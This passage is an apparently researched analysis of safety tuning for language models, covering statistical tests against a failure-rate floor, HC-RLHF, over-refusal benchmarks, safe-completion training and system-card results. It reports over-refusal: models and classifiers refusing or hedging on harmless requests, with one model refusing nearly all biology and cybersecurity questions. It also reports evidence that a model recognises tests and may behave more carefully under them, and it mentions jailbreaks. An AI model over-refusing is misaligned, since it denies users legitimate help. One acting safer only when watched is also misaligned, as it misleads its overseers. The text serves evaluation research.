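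In one experiment, Xie and colleagues combined two of the remedies by training s1.1-7B through adapters on rewritten DirectRefusal data. Afterward, 98.7% of its responses were safe, and its reasoning accuracy was 59.2, slightly above the untuned model's 57.8. If these scores are right, there was almost no loss on these tests. But the control, which used adapters with the original data, has exactly the same scores as the untuned model on three safety tests and two reasoning tests. Either that training barely changed the model, which would be odd given how well adapters worked for Mou and colleagues, or some scores are copying errors.

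To separate the causes, researchers could compare long, varied refusals written by another model with short, fixed refusals in the model's own words, and train on each both with and without adapters. They would need to stop every run at the same level of safety and count refusals of harmless prompts as lost performance. In the meantime, adapters are a sensible first choice for a developer because they take little compute to train and have the best results at nearly equal safety. The training data should also include harmless prompts with proper answers, because none of the projections directly trains a model to answer them.

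## Checking the tuned model against the floor

The tuned model may fall short of the floor even if the developer chose the weight carefully, so the developer has to test it on new prompts. These should include harmless prompts, to measure what users lose through safety tuning.

### How many tests a limit requires

Suppose a model responds unsafely to a share p of prompts. Its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

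$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

It takes 300 tests without a failure to support a failure-rate limit of 1%, and about 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%. Many published test sets are much smaller. SafeDPO's perfect score on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, for example, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

Insisting on a clean run also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests. Its chances improve if the developer runs more tests and allows a few failures:

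| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a 0.1% limit | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,520 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

The developer has to pick a row before testing. Adding 1,750 tests whenever the first 3,000 produce exactly one failure gives the model a second chance, and a model exactly at the limit then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

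The tests also have to be independent. Ten responses to each of 300 prompts provide little more information than 300 tests if the model nearly always treats a given prompt the same way. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful responses, 3,000 tests in which it finds none support a limit no lower than 0.125%.

### Why the test prompts must be new

A developer can't reliably check the model on the same prompts used to choose the weight, because every version tried is another chance to pass by luck. If a developer tries 20 versions that are all exactly at the floor, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Methods that adjust the weight during training have a similar problem. They keep raising the weight until measured safety reaches the floor, so meeting the floor on those prompts mostly shows that the adjustment worked.

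A fresh test set is valid for only one attempt. If the model fails and the developer retrains it and repeats the test, the old prompts have already influenced which model is being tested. The developer can collect new prompts each time, but should also plan for the extra attempts. If each of two attempts is allowed a 2.5% risk of passing a model that fails more than 0.1% of the time, each attempt needs about 3,700 tests with no failures.

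SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar case from outside tests of the model's potential for biological misuse, before its release in November 2026. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. This is a clear improvement on those requests, but new requests of the same kind would better test whether the fix is general.

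Even a valid pass applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. Suppose a model fails on 0.05% of ordinary prompts and on 20% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. If jailbreaks make up 0.1% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.07%, within a limit of 0.1%. If a working jailbreak then spreads online and jailbreaks rise to 1% of prompts, the rate becomes 0.25%, though the model hasn't changed. Published tests can differ far more than this. Xie and colleagues' R1-ACT models looked safe on one set of harmful prompts but not on another.

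A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when tested, even a perfectly representative set of prompts will make it look safer than it is.

### A statistical test inside the training procedure

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes the final test part of the method. HC-RLHF, as the method is called, extends Safe RLHF and has four steps:

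1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.
2. Train for the highest reward on the training set, under a deliberately pessimistic version of the floor.
3. Score the trained model's responses to the held-out prompts, and compute a lower bound on its true average safety.
4. Return the model if the lower bound meets the floor. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

With m held-out prompts, the model passes if

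$$\bar g - t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \;\ge\; b$$

where ḡ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the safety scores. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ, the risk of error that the developer accepts. Training uses a larger margin, because a model that just meets the floor on its training prompts would often fail on new ones. For batches of B responses, the researchers replace t/√m with about

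$$\frac{4t}{\sqrt B} + \frac{2t}{\sqrt m}$$

Suppose the safety scores have a standard deviation of 10, δ is 10%, and there are 4,000 held-out prompts. A model then passes if its measured average is at least 0.2 above the floor. In training with batches of 128, though, the model has to average about 5 above the floor. Most candidates should therefore pass easily, but they may give up reward to be safer than the test requires.

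The theorem guarantees that the procedure has at most a δ probability of returning a model below the floor. This is weaker than guaranteeing that a returned model has a 90% chance of being safe. If every candidate were slightly below the floor, nearly 10% would pass, all of them unsafe.

The guarantee assumes that the average score is close to normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of scores unless a few extreme ones dominate. The t-test is a poor choice for rare failures. If the sample contains none, the standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound on the failure rate would also be zero. The 3/n rule avoids this. For scores within a known range, the researchers also offer Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires a larger margin. If scores could range from −30 to 30, the margin in the example would be 1.0 instead of 0.2.

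The researchers also assume that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, but acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. They implicitly assume that the safety scorer is right, too. They trained theirs without the safe-or-unsafe labels that give the Safe RLHF scorer its zero point, so the procedure can guarantee an average safety score of at least 0, but no one knows how safe a score of 0 is.

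In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a δ of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model below the floor. By the reasoning above, this puts an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just low enough to support the claim, although the runs weren't fully independent because they resampled the same data. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment is evidence that the training margin works, but not that the test catches bad models.

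In further tests on Llama-3.2-3B, with one run at each floor, HC-RLHF met floors of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 12, while Safe RLHF missed the two highest. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. These are good results, but the larger training margin means that HC-RLHF was trained toward a higher average than Safe RLHF at the same stated floor. The guarantee comes from the held-out test, which a developer could also apply to a model trained with Safe RLHF.

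HC-RLHF belongs to a family of methods called Seldonian algorithms, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) traces to earlier work on digital marketing. These algorithms can reject a bad model but can't repair it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) shows how to use a model that fails by rejecting enough of its responses to bring the expected risk within the limit. This method also works for models that someone else trained, but limiting expected risk protects less against an unlucky outcome than a high-probability bound does.

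### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything could pass any of these safety tests. Researchers use harmless prompts that look harmful to detect over-refusal. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) lists three sets of these prompts from 2024: XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest.

A safety classifier can't score these tests because it approves the refusal of a harmless request as a safe response (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026). Many researchers instead search for phrases such as "I cannot", but this misses refusals worded differently. OR-Bench uses a language model to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal and also covers harmless tasks on sensitive material, such as translating an offensive text.

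*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a refusal that also blocks safe related requests, lectures the user or ends the conversation). Level 2 covers hedged answers that may omit key details. Raising the safety floor may well produce more hedged answers before it produces more outright refusals, and a search for refusal phrases would miss this change.

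The older tests have become too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tried six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a range of sets:

| Harmless test set | Refusals written by the models |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4–2.8% |
| OKTest and CoCoNot | at most 1.7% |
| FalseReject | 15.2–45.2% |

FalseReject is therefore much more useful for comparing current models. Its refusal rates don't measure how often ordinary users are refused, because the set consists of difficult cases. If one harmless request in 200 were that difficult, a 45% refusal rate on those requests would affect about 0.2% of all harmless requests.

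Low refusal rates on harmless text requests don't carry over to speech, either. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of audio models, Gemini 2.5 refused an average of 66.2% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. Every model refused less when it also received a written description of the background, so missing context probably explains some of these refusals.

Refusals can come from outside the model, since a provider may also run a classifier that blocks requests and a filter that removes finished responses. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harder prompts from OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Lowering the safety weight in training would not reduce the classifier's refusals, which were almost three quarters of the total.

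### Scoring the response instead of the request

Some over-refusal comes from training a model either to comply fully or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Its first example is a question about the electrical set-up for igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full details when the question was worded neutrally, like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the neutral wording, and suggested professional standards, manufacturers' data and a checklist for suppliers.

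The first stage of training uses examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

$$\text{reward} = h \times s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering something else of use. Invented scores for the locked phone illustrate the effect:

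| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Maker's recovery route | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training on harmful prompts no longer favours a bare refusal, the easy solution that Bai and colleagues' models had learned. But the product doesn't enforce a safety floor. If the full answer's safety score were 0.8, its reward would also be 0.8, higher than the fully compliant answer's. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but this reward enforces those constraints firmly only when violations score close to zero.

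Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a controlled pair of models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each, and sorted the prompts into harmless, malicious and dual-use (requests that could serve either purpose). In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on the other two kinds. They also report that the remaining failures were less severe and that helpfulness rose substantially.

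The controlled pair is good evidence that the form of safety training matters. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence, because the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also changed its policy on illicit activity to allow general information that it had previously refused to give, so some of the added helpfulness may come from the looser policy rather than better training.

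Helpfulness is averaged only over safe responses, so the two models' averages can cover different prompts. If one model answers a dual-use question unsafely and the other gives a cautious partial answer, only the partial answer counts, and it may lower the safer model's average. Comparing helpfulness only on prompts where both models responded safely would avoid this.

### Figures for released models

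Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists the share of responses to challenging prompts that don't break its policies:

| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
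| Violence | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Harassment | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% |

A model that refused everything would score 100% in every row. The test sets may also be small. The extremism scores here and in OpenAI's August 2026 update for GPT-5.6, including 90.6%, 92.5% and 94.3%, all fit a set of 53 prompts. If the set is that size, GPT-5.5's lower score reflects four failures, and a perfect score only rules out failure rates above about 5.5%. OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

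OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, which are the right two measures for someone choosing between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in this comparison, and is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary caveats. But OpenAI runs its benchmarks of challenging prompts without the safeguards around the model, so the results don't include refusals that a separate classifier adds.

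Anthropic also reports both measures. It describes Claude Opus 5 as having a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That can be true despite the many refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, since most of those came from the classifier and the prompts were unusually hard. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Those two results aren't enough to tell whether Sonnet 5 has a better trade-off or just a stricter setting.

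Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable in cybersecurity, and says its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. They block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's.

Independent tests of Fable 5 suggest how much such a margin can affect users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It also refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and the system switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers, which is closer to what a user of the whole system gets. It also published a set that counted every refusal as a failure, which is closer to what Fable 5 itself contributes.

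None of these comparisons isolates the loss from safety tuning, because they compare a new model with an older one or with a competitor. Suppose a developer had these invented results:

| | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 94% | 6% |
| New model before safety tuning | 60% | 1% |
| New model as released | 97% | 4% |

If the developer published only the first and last rows, the new model would look better in both respects, and safety tuning would seem to have no downside. The middle row shows that tuning added 3 percentage points of unnecessary refusals. If the refusal rate in that row were 4%, the published figures would be the same, but tuning would have added none.

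*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) includes such a baseline. Of 913 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, Mistral-7B refused 12 (1.33%) and the safety-tuned SafeMoE-XL refused 17 (1.86%). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. It may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers detected refusals by their similarity to standard phrases, which untuned models use less consistently.

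A developer could publish an untuned model's scores without releasing it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same checkpoint, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. Running that variant and the released model on the same harmless biology questions would measure how much usefulness the safeguards remove. Scores from versions with weaker and stronger safeguards would help show whether a small change in the floor could recover much of the lost usefulness.
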